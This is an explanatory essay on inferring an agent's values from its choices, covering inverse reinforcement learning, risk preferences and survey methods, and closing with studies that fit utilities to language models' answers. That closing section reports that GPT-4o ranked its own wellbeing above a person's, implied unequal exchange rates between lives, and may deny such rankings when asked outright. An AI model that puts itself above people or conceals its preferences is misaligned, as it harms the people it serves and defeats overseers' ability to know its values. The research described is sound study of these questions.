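Even if we know an agent's beliefs, we can't always tell whether it cares about the world or only about its own observations. Let o stand for everything the agent will observe, a for its actions and l for everything it will never observe. For any utility function u(o, a, l), we can define

u'(o, a) = E[u(o, a, l) | o, a],

which is the average of u over the hidden facts, given what the agent saw and did. Each course of action has the same expected value under u' as under u, so an agent that maximises one behaves exactly like an agent that maximises the other.

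Suppose Croft gives money to feed a child he'll never meet, and he assigns a utility of 10 to the child being fed. A good report from the charity makes him 90% sure that the child has eaten, and a bad report makes him 20% sure. A second person, who cares only about the reports and values a good one at 9 and a bad one at 2, would make the same donations.

The second person would not bribe the charity to send good reports, even to save money, because u' depends on actions as well as observations. A good report that Croft had paid for would be poor evidence that anyone had eaten, so u', like u, assigns it a low value. The difference between u and u' matters when a helper knows more than Croft does. If the charity is a fraud that sends everyone good reports, a helper who maximises u will send the money elsewhere, while one who maximises u' will leave it where it is.

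Most people would say that Croft cares about the child, partly because that explanation is simpler than assuming a separate value for every combination of report and bribe. Simplicity helps less when we also have to work out how well an agent pursues its goals.

### An agent that wants the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more watching would add no information. At least three combinations of reward and planner explain why Croft always turns left in the museum.

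| Croft's planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | What Croft does | Better room for Croft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the best room | 1 | 0 | Turns left, to A | A |
| Goes to the worst room | −1 | 0 | Turns left, to A | B |
| Turns left whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Turns left, to A | Neither |

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Watching Croft in other museums may not help, because an irrational planner can behave in any way in each new environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that varied environments can remove much of the ambiguity about an agent's reward when the agent is rational. An assistant who knows only the policy also can't guarantee a small loss, because whatever the assistant does, some reward makes the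 loss at least half the worst possible.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce the policy with one short extra step that applies the planner to the reward, so no pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy itself. An explanation in which the agent follows the policy but wants nothing adds only a line or two to a description of the policy, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so an agent that minimises −R is about as simple as one that maximises R.

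These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that the correct explanation is much more complex than the empty ones, because a realistic account of human error would need so much detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

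However, the conjecture may matter less than it seems. If the shortest way to compute Croft's policy is to run his real planner on his real reward, then the shortest program that describes him as acting this way but wanting nothing will also contain both. Searching for the simplest program could therefore recover his real planner and reward without establishing which part of the program represents what he wants.

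### Assuming how people go wrong

People often agree on how to interpret each other's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. One plausible assumption is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out a Croft who always seeks the worst room. It's harder to say how good people are, and at which tasks.

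*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who thinks the student values short-term rewards too highly might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, when in fact the student underestimated the work. A noisy choice model wouldn't reveal this either, because it treats mistakes as random and this one always goes in the same direction. If the student's friends explain how long papers take, the student will start earlier next time, which someone who enjoyed the late nights might not do.

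An observer may be unable to tell from the output that the model of behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a method with the wrong model still returns a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own. Skalse and Abate argue that no simple model can fully capture how people's preferences affect their behaviour, so some error is inevitable.

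Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the observer's model and the inferred reward can still be hugely wrong. But the proof uses a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely.

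They also prove a reassuring result. Let θ be the numbers that describe the true reward and θ̃ the observer's estimate. Under certain conditions,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average error in the model of behaviour).

The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities of the observed actions distinguish one reward from another. A better model of people therefore guarantees a better estimate of the reward. In experiments that included simulated biases and data from real people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the estimated reward.

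This guarantee is useful mainly for familiar situations, because the average on the right covers only states that the person visits. The reward of a room behind a locked door has no effect on what Croft does, so no positive c would satisfy the conditions, and the theorem doesn't apply to that room. Hong and colleagues also note that a small error in the reward will cause a large loss in some new environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for new environments when the person is slightly mistaken, but it assumes that a reward close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour. The student's habit of underestimating work may not be equivalent to any small change in what the student wants.

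### Learning how people go wrong

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases turned rewards into plans on a grid of good and bad squares. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that people plan in the same way in similar environments. People could still have been seeking the worst outcomes, so they also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows the true rewards for some tasks.

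In their experiments, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the harm from this was much larger than the benefit of learning. Better networks might reduce that harm. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, which may be flawed in any way.

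To use either approach, we need a reason to think that people make the same kinds of mistakes in the new task as in the old ones. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. An experimenter can know the reward by paying volunteers to reach a green square, but nobody can set up practice runs with a known reward for choosing a career or deciding what should happen in a thousand years. A model of error that passes every test on the grid might be badly wrong about those decisions.

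We could ask people what they want, but relying on their answers assumes that they are more reliable when they describe their goals than when they act on them. The student would say that the aim was to finish on time, and we should probably believe it. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their values, and that some people change their minds about the rational choice in the Allais paradox after hearing an argument. We can check what people say against what they do in everyday matters, but for distant choices we may have only their answers, which small changes in the question could alter.

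Looking inside the agent could help when behaviour can't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. Her reasoning would use the odds of the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second. But we can detect this difference only if we can tell which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

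### What counts as the same outcome

Suppose Croft takes an apple when he could have had a banana. He may prefer apples, but Schwarz points out that someone in this position might instead want to leave the banana for a friend, or like taking whatever is on the left. We could avoid prejudging what Croft cares about by including every detail in the description of the outcome (an apple, on the left, on a Monday afternoon in Paris, with a banana left over), but then he would never face the same outcome twice.

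The Croft in the earlier example chose Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over Lays and Lays over Jaffa Cakes. No utility function for the three snacks fits these choices. But if each snack counts as a different outcome depending on the alternative, so that "a Kit Kat when the alternative is Jaffa Cakes" differs from "a Kit Kat when the alternative is Lays", there are six outcomes and three separate comparisons. Any utility function that ranks the chosen outcome higher in each pair then fits.

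The drawback of this flexibility is that we can infer nothing about one choice from another. Ten snacks make 45 pairs, which gives 90 outcomes when they are described in this way. Even after seeing Croft choose from 44 of the pairs, we would have no basis for predicting the last choice.

Rohin Shah has argued that calling a system a utility maximiser doesn't establish that it is pursuing a goal, since some artificial utility function of this kind fits almost any behaviour. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, which refers to his argument, considers ways to exclude the artificial functions but objects to each. The commenter says we can't require utility functions to be simple, because human values are complicated, or to depend only on the present state of the world, because people also care about how it came about.

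An observer can therefore extend inferences beyond the data only by treating some outcomes that differ in detail as the same. The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, leaving a banana for a friend makes an outcome different, while the day of the week usually doesn't. But the observer then has to judge which preferences are rational before inferring any, so the inferred preferences depend partly on that judgement.

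We can also justify a description by testing its predictions. If Croft chose between ten snacks by flipping a coin for every pair, his 45 choices would have only about a one in ten million chance of fitting a single ranking. So if they do fit one, that is strong evidence that he chose by the type of snack, or by something correlated with it. This makes the triviality argument much less worrying for ordinary choices, since a coarse description has passed a test it could have failed. But the test covers only the kinds of situation in the data. If Croft made all 45 choices alone, we can't tell from them whether he would leave the last Kit Kat for a friend.

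### When the observer has the wrong menu

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) imagine that Alice orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich. If it was the only box with aubergine, she probably likes aubergine. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie. In one of their experiments, participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item. They judged the evidence strongest when someone took that item alone and gave up four others, and much weaker when someone took it with three others and gave up only one. A model that infers preferences by working backwards from a noisy choice rule produced a similar ranking.

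The observer may also be wrong about which options are available. Croft prefers a Kit Kat to Lays by 0.7, but his local shop has run out of Kit Kats, so he buys Lays every day. An observer who thinks both are in stock will see him consistently choose Lays over Kit Kats. Using the noisy choice model with β = 10, the observer would infer from a hundred purchases that Croft prefers Lays by at least 0.35, with 95% confidence. After a thousand purchases, that figure rises to 0.58. More data therefore make the observer more confident and the error larger, although the observer will predict Croft's purchases correctly until the shop restocks Kit Kats.

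Leaving out an option that Croft did have is less harmful. If the shop also sold peanuts and the observer didn't know, Croft's purchases would still show that he prefers Lays to everything else on the observer's list that the shop stocked. The observer would only miss that he also prefers them to peanuts. But even a correct stock list can mislead the observer if Croft never noticed the peanuts, because he can't have rejected something he didn't know he could buy.

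## Extending inferred values to large and unfamiliar choices

An observer who has identified Croft's menus, beliefs and mistakes exactly still knows only about the choices Croft has made. To predict what he would do with a million dollars, or with a kind of option he has never encountered, the observer needs some assumption that links the new choice to past ones. Economists usually get this assumption by fitting a formula to past choices. Survey researchers ask people directly about choices they haven't faced. A more recent proposal is to infer unknown values from known ones.

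### Two formulas for one choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), quoted in Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), described how economists predict choices they haven't observed. Economists usually have data on only some of the options that interest them. They pick a family of utility functions that differ in a few adjustable numbers, estimate those numbers from the observed choices, and predict each unobserved choice by finding the option with the highest estimated utility.

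The family of formulas we assume for utility greatly affects what we infer about other choices. Suppose Croft is indifferent between $7 for sure and a coin flip that pays $21 or nothing. Two common formulas for the utility of winning x dollars fit this choice: 1 − e^(−ax) with a at about 0.069, and x^b with b at about 0.63. We can use each formula to work out the sure sum that Croft would find as good as a coin flip for a different prize.

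| Prize in the coin flip | Sure sum under 1 − e^(−ax) | Sure sum under x^b |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $6.80 | $6.67 |
| $21 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| $100 | $10.07 | $33.33 |
| $1,000 | $10.08 | $333 |
| $1 million | $10.08 | $333,333 |

The formulas differ by 13 cents at $20 and by more than $333,000 at $1 million. Very careful measurements around $20 might rule out one of them, but not a function that follows one formula up to $30 and then bends towards the other.

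The first formula also has an absurd consequence that isn't obvious from the small choice. Its utility never rises above 1, and $7 already has a utility of 0.38, so Croft must prefer $7 to any gamble with less than a 38% chance of winning, however large the prize. Rabin credits this example to Hansson (1988) and gives the figure as 40%.

### Rabin's theorem

In 2000 Rabin proved that similar absurdities follow without assuming any particular formula. Suppose Croft maximises the expected utility of his total wealth, and each extra dollar is worth no more to him than the one before. Suppose also that at every level of wealth he refuses a coin flip in which he would lose $100 or gain $110. Then he must also refuse any coin flip in which he could lose $1,000, however much he could win.

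We can prove this by dividing wealth into blocks of $110, with one block starting at Croft's current wealth. If he refuses the small bet when his wealth is at the bottom of a block, the $110 above must be worth no more to him than the $100 below, so an average dollar in that block is worth at most 10/11 of an average dollar in the $100 below it. Those $100 are the top part of the next block down, where dollars are worth least, so an average dollar in that whole lower block is worth at least as much. The average value of a dollar therefore falls by at least one eleventh from each block to the next one up.

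Let an average dollar in the block just above Croft's current wealth have a utility of 1. Then all the money in the world can add at most

110 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 110 × 11 = 1,210.

Going down, an average dollar is worth at least 1.1 in the first block, 1.1² in the second, and so on. A loss of $990 removes nine blocks, which costs Croft at least

110 × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹) ≈ 1,643.

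No prize is worth more than 1,210, so Croft must refuse an even chance of losing $990, and certainly of losing $1,000.

The refusals have such large implications because their effects compound. If the value of an extra dollar falls by one-eleventh with every $110 Croft gains, then once he is $10,000 richer, a dollar is worth less than a five-thousandth of what it is worth to him now. Nobody's valuation of money falls that fast. Yet plenty of people would turn down the small bet, and many of them put their savings in shares, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false of them.

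### Ways out of the theorem

Some economists doubt that anyone refuses the small bet at every level of wealth. We have usually seen a person refuse it at only one level, which implies very little. If each dollar below Croft's current wealth is worth 1.2 units of utility to him and each dollar above it is worth 1, he will refuse to risk $100 to win $110 but will risk $1,000 to win anything over $1,200.

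How far this helps depends on how soon the refusals stop. Suppose Croft would refuse the small bet at any wealth between $1,000 below his present level and $1,000 above it. The block argument then implies that he needs a prize of at least about $3,200 before he will risk $1,000, which is cautious but believable. If he would keep refusing until he was $10,000 richer, he needs a prize of at least $2.3 million. So the doubt has to be about whether he would still refuse after fairly ordinary changes in wealth. A utility function with a bend at exactly today's wealth also implies that Croft would accept the bet tomorrow if he found $200 in a drawer, and it's hard to see why he should.

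The bend in Croft's utility curve could move as his wealth changes. If he cares about gains and losses, and each dollar lost counts 1.2 times as much as a dollar gained, he refuses the small bet however rich he is and still takes the large one at good odds. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes a similar reply from Cox and Sadiraj, who argued that Rabin's problem arises for the expected utility of wealth but not for the expected utility of income. Rabin suspected that people are cautious about small bets mainly because they especially dislike losses.

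This is probably the best solution, but it makes prediction harder. The observer has to know what Croft counts as no change. If he expected a pay rise of $5,000 and gets $2,000, he may see it as a loss. Schilbach points out in *Risk Preferences I*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that people may experience an outcome this way when their income falls short of what they expected. An observer who has seen Croft choose only at his present wealth must also assume that he'd feel the same way about gains and losses if he were rich. And measuring utility in winnings doesn't guarantee sensible predictions. Croft's $7 and $21 were winnings, and the exponential formula still implied that he would turn down a 30% chance of a billion dollars.

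Dropping the independence axiom doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that don't assume expected utility.

### Does caution carry over from one choice to another?

A formula fitted to one kind of risk may not predict choices about another, because people may not have a stable level of caution. Economists usually explain caution by the falling value of extra money, but Schilbach lists other reasons why people insure themselves. They may want to sleep better during a storm, find it easier to plan when fewer things can go wrong, or fear the regret of having turned down cover they later needed. If a homeowner buys flood insurance for peace of mind, a formula that attributes the purchase to the falling value of extra money will wrongly predict how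 the homeowner invests.

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, used insurance companies' records to study the deductibles that households chose, with real money at stake, for their cars and homes. (A deductible is the part of each claim that the household pays itself.) They assumed that households maximise expected utility and know how often they are likely to claim, and found that a single level of risk aversion per household could not explain the choices. Many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars, although both decisions concerned the same sort of contract.

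In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) tested the weaker claim that people who are more cautious than their peers in one setting are also more cautious than their peers in another. If everyone were twice as cautious about homes as about cars, a test of a single level of risk aversion would fail, but the ranking of households by caution would be the same in both settings.

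Their data came from 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. In 2004 the company introduced new benefits, so most employees had to make new choices. They chose how much cover to buy for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, and short- and long-term disability, and how much of their retirement saving to put in low-risk funds. Within each type of insurance, the options differed essentially in how much financial risk they left with the employee, not in which doctors the employee could see.

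The table gives some of the correlations. The last column converts each one into the chance that someone who is more cautious than most in one setting is also more cautious than most in the other, assuming caution follows a normal distribution. If the correlation were zero, this chance would be 50%.

| Pair of decisions | Correlation | Chance of being on the same side |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.77 | 78% |
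| Health and prescription drugs | 0.55 | 69% |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.29 | 59% |
| Health and retirement saving | 0.06 | 52% |

Every correlation between retirement saving and a type of insurance was about 0.07 or less. Einav and colleagues checked whether the insurance choices were correlated with each other only because the same people expected to be ill or injured more often, but adjusting for predicted and actual claims barely changed those correlations.

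This result supports extrapolation more than it may seem to, because an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic information did. The correlation between health insurance and retirement saving choices was also stronger among people who seemed to pay more attention to their finances. For example, it was 0.08 among those who had adjusted their investments during the year and 0.05 among the rest. Attentive people may have more consistent attitudes, or they may just make fewer mistakes. But even a correlation of 0.08 is nearly useless for predicting what one person will do.

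Einav and colleagues also fitted a model with one level of risk aversion per person. It let caution differ between settings, but by the same amount for everybody. Just over 30% of employees made six choices that could fit such a model. The allowance is generous, and it limits how an observer can use the result. If we know only that Croft is more cautious than 80% of his colleagues, we can predict his choice in a new setting by looking at how his colleagues choose there, but we can't do this for a choice that nobody has faced.

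The Alcoa decisions involved broadly similar sums, typically a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, so differences in size alone don't explain the weak link with retirement saving. But size also seems to matter. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, compared households' deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with the maximum cover they chose in two kinds of liability insurance, where the stakes are far larger. The households' ranking was stable when the stakes were of the same magnitude, but not when they were of very different magnitudes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this.

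Flood insurance is useful here because each contract includes a small decision about the deductible and a large one about the limit on cover. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues examined the contracts of over 100,000 households in *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*. More than 94% chose one of the two lowest deductibles out of six. A standard model can explain these choices only if the median household has a relative risk aversion of 108. At a relative risk aversion of 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and at 2 a quarter as much. At 108, becoming 1% richer cuts the value of a dollar by about two thirds. Someone like that would refuse any coin flip that might cost 1% of their wealth, however large the prize. It is much easier to believe that the households had some other reason for choosing low deductibles.

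Assuming that risk attitudes are stable can still be useful. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) first find the range of attitudes that would fit each household's deductible choices in three lines of insurance, using a model that includes expected utility and several alternatives. They then narrow the range by assuming that each household's attitudes are the same across all three. That seems reasonable for three similar deductibles, but the field evidence gives us little reason to assume it for a decision with a thousand times as much at stake.

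### Asking about choices people haven't faced

A survey can ask about stakes that no experimenter could pay for. In a 1997 paper, Robert Barsky and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were their family's only earner and could swap a secure job for one that was equally likely to double their income for life or cut it by a third. Under the formula behind the flood-insurance figure, someone who takes the new job has a relative risk aversion of at most 2. (At exactly 2, utility is −1/income. If current income is 1, the new job gives a utility of −1/2 or −3/2, which average to −1, the same as the old job.) A single question can thus give direct evidence about lifetime income, without extrapolating from a $100 bet.

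Survey respondents don't have to live with the options they choose, so their answers may not show what they would really do. Barsky and colleagues checked some of their survey answers against how people said they behaved, and Dohmen and colleagues did something similar in 2011. According to Einav and colleagues, the 2011 study found that a general attitude to risk explained little in absolute terms but did well compared with other predictors. These checks can mislead, because someone who likes to seem daring may choose the risky job in the survey and also exaggerate how often they take risks. The two answers will then agree even if neither is true.

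For goods that people can buy, researchers can do a stricter check by comparing what people say they would pay with what they do pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had measured both in the same way. In the median of the 83 comparisons, the hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, less than the factor of two or three that many economists expected. But the ratios varied widely, and some were much higher.

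Murphy and colleagues found that the most useful remedy for exaggerated answers was to ask people to choose between options instead of naming a price. They found weaker evidence that some methods of correcting the answers help, and that people exaggerate more about public goods. They caution that their results depended heavily on how they set up the statistical analysis, and that no complete theory explained why people exaggerate.

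We could use the median gap as a correction. Banzhaf's survey put the average household's value for a programme of stream and forest restoration between $44 and $210. If those households exaggerated by a factor of 1.35, the range for real payments would be about $33 to $156. If they exaggerated by a factor of 3, it would be about $15 to $70. Because the result depends so much on the factor, the correction has to come from goods that resemble the one we care about, and for an unfamiliar choice there may be none. Researchers can measure the gap for a mug or a small donation because they can make people pay, but they can't do that for a lifetime's income, so anyone who applies the same correction there is extrapolating again.

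Exaggeration does less damage to rankings. If Croft says he would pay $135 for one programme and $270 for another, and both answers are 35% too high, he still prefers the second. So a survey might show which of two distant outcomes someone prefers even when it gives a poor idea of what they would sacrifice for either. This works only if the person exaggerates both by about the same amount. People might easily exaggerate more about the option that sounds nobler. (There is also the possibility that the question creates the preference that the answer reports.)

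### Inferring values from other values

We often know what people want without having watched them choose or asked them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never run away from one. He is also confident that the French president Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, feels the same way. He uses the term "value generalisation problem" for the difficulty of predicting how someone values outcomes they have never shown any attitude towards. The problem gets worse as an AI system becomes more capable, because the system can bring about more outcomes that people have never reacted to.

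One way to make such predictions is to use data about other people. Spotify can suggest a band that a listener has never heard because it knows what similar listeners enjoy. De Font-Reaulx thinks this works in some areas but not for highly personal situations or outcomes with no precedent. The Alcoa rankings had the same limitation, since we could use them only where other employees had already chosen.

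His alternative is to ask why people value things. Macron's cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and believes that scorpions sting. We can infer the dislike of scorpions from that aim and that belief. In general, de Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is the value that the person gives o for its own sake, and the sum covers the other outcomes xᵢ that o makes more or less likely. His simple version of the impact term compares the expected value from x if o happens with the expected value from x if it doesn't. It reduces to

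Impact(o, x) = [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)].

This is a change in probability multiplied by a difference in value, as in a comparison between two gambles. The probabilities must be the person's own beliefs about what o would cause. People at high risk of flu may be more likely to get vaccinated, for example, so flu could be more common among vaccinated people even if the vaccine works.

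De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 8%, and that the sore arm and the trip to the clinic lower her utility by 0.5. If she gets vaccinated only to avoid flu, avoiding it must be worth at least 0.5/0.12, or about 4.2, to her. We can use this value to estimate what an unfamiliar option is worth to her. Suppose a company invents a nasal spray, which Miriam has never heard of, that would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she comes to believe the company, the spray must be worth at least 0.15 × 4.2, or about 0.6, to her before we count any side effects. If she turns out to be immune to flu, the spray is worth nothing.

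An ordinary utility function might show that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but de Font-Reaulx objects that it can't represent the fact that she values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. An algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour could also miss this connection, infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and then recommend a vaccine that no longer works.

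V(x) already includes the value of whatever x leads to. If flu is bad partly because Miriam would miss a week's work, adding the missed work as a separate effect of not being vaccinated would count it twice. The sum assumes that each effect has the same value whatever happens to the others.

### Where known aims run out

De Font-Reaulx concludes that people's values are not irreducibly complex, because this structure makes them predictable. He cites a large body of neuroscience in which researchers explain motivation by calculations of expected value. The structure does reduce how much we have to learn. If Croft cares about a thousand outcomes only because they affect his health, income, family, friends and free time, we can work out how much he values each outcome from those five values and his beliefs, at least for small changes. But the evidence that people calculate doesn't show how many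 things they value for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx himself mentions freedom of speech, the survival of tigers and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. If Croft wants tigers to survive whether or not he or anyone he knows will ever see one, we can't infer this from his wish for good health and would have to learn it separately.

We also can't always tell an aim from a means, just as we couldn't tell whether Croft liked room A or turning left. Miriam might get vaccinated because she fears flu, because her employer requires it, or out of civic duty. Seeing whether she still gets vaccinated in a year when the vaccine doesn't work would help, but most of us would ask her.

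Beliefs raise a further problem when the outcome is unfamiliar. Someone who has never heard of a technology has no opinion about its effects. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, but that judgement may depend on whether they first read an advertisement or a list of side effects. He leaves open the related question of what an AI system should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. The system could help them smoke, as they now want, or go by what they would want if they knew the truth. The formula can be used to calculate a value under each set of beliefs, but it doesn't determine which value the system should act on.

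The method is strongest when an outcome is bad for everything a person cares about. A disaster that kills most of humanity would be terrible for Croft's health, his family and nearly all his plans. We can predict that he would hate it without knowing how he weighs these against each other. De Font-Reaulx is right that this prediction doesn't require anyone to have lived through such a disaster.

Suppose Croft earns $1,200 a week and has 40 hours of free time. He turns down extra work at $29 an hour and accepts it at $31, so an hour of free time is worth about $30 to him. His employer then offers him 20 more free hours a week for lower pay. If the rate stays at $30, he would give up as much as $600 a week. But if his utility is the product of his income and his free hours, which also implies a rate of $30 at present, he would give up at most $400. For one extra hour, the two assumptions give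 similar answers, $30 and about $29.30.

In this example, we know both of Croft's aims and what the offer would do to each. But we can't infer from his choices how the rate changes as he gets more free time and less money, just as we couldn't infer from his purchases of rice and beans how many beans he would give up for a great deal more rice. De Font-Reaulx's formula requires those rates as inputs. Without them, we can use it to infer that Croft would want to prevent a catastrophe, but not whether he would give up a third of his income for life to halve the risk of one.

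## What the choices of AI systems show about their values

A researcher can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, 180,000 questions about what it would prefer, which is more than anyone could get Croft to answer. The researcher can also reverse the order of the options, reword the question, or start again with a copy that has no memory of the earlier answers. Language models would be among the easiest agents to understand if a shortage of choices were the only obstacle to knowing an agent's values.

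### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and including AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to reply with a single letter.

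The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the researchers had each of 23 models choose between the outcomes in 8,965 of them, or 7%. They started with random pairs, then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had appeared in few questions and had similar estimated utilities. As with gambles, close choices are the most informative. A model's answers can vary, so they asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

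To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome o varies around an average μ(o) with variance σ²(o), following a normal distribution. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages differ by 0.84 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 80% of the time. This is a noisy choice model in which each outcome has its own amount of noise. A computer adjusts the 1,000 unknown numbers, two for each outcome, until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones.

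Mazeika and colleagues compared the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with those for a program that answers at random.

| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on pairs left out of the fitting | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

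The first figure for random answers is above 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. More capable models generally gave more consistent answers. For these models, the utility fitted to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

The researchers also tried to predict the utilities from the internal activity of some of the models, using a linear formula. In the smallest model the predictions were little better than chance, but in the largest one they examined, they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. This is useful evidence, because choices alone can't show that anything inside an agent corresponds to the utilities. It doesn't prove that the model uses this information when it chooses.

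Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". The 92% figure shows that GPT-4o's answers have a great deal of structure, but the pairs left out of the fitting were new combinations of the same 500 outcomes. The fitted utility function is a list of 500 numbers, one for each outcome, and without a further assumption it implies nothing about any other outcome.

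### Going beyond the list

In one test, the models could answer freely. For example, the researchers asked which painting a model would save if a particular museum caught fire, then checked whether it named the painting with the highest fitted utility. The most capable models named the top option in more than 60% of such questions, much more often than if they had picked at random from a long list, so the fitted utilities predict something beyond one-letter answers. But a model trained on a lot of text about one famous painting might choose it in both formats for that reason alone. In both formats, the model also only says what it would do in an imaginary fire.

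To compare amounts of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues used a formula. They assumed that N units of a good X have the utility

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

and estimated a and b separately for each good. From these curves they calculated exchange rates. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny such rankings if someone asks it outright.

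The formula often fitted the answers very well, but exchange rates can be extremely sensitive to it. Suppose one year of healthy life for Ann has a utility 2 higher than one for Bob, and a is 0.04 for Bob. Matching one year for Ann would then take e^(2/0.04), or about 5 × 10²¹, years for Bob. If a is 0.05 instead, the number is about 22,000 times smaller. A chart of such rates in the paper's first version includes one of 6.4 × 10²¹. Everyone now alive will live for a combined total of less than a trillion years, so no choice about real people could involve such a quantity. Moderate rates are much less sensitive. The same change in a would reduce a rate of ten to about six.

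Some of the trends were also fragile. The first version reported that more capable models had a slightly stronger preference for outcomes that would give them non-coercive power, with a correlation of 0.33. In the later version, the correlation is 0.12 and the researchers report no trend.

### Order, wording and the right to decline

When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Critics can reasonably ask whether an agent has preferences at all if swapping two labels changes its choice.

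Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o always answered "A" when the options were a car and $3,000, but it chose the same option in either order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Counting such cases as ties also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other answers. This is a good reply to the claim that the answers are meaningless, but averaging over the two orders can distort the size of a preference. For example, a model might choose x over y 73% of the time if it had no bias towards either letter. If a strong bias towards "A" raises this to 98% when x comes first and lowers it to 12% when x comes second, the average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference.

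Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, deal with this by estimating each model's bias towards a position along with its preferences. They found large biases in several of their 20 models. Their method can recover the 73%, provided the bias works the same way for every question.

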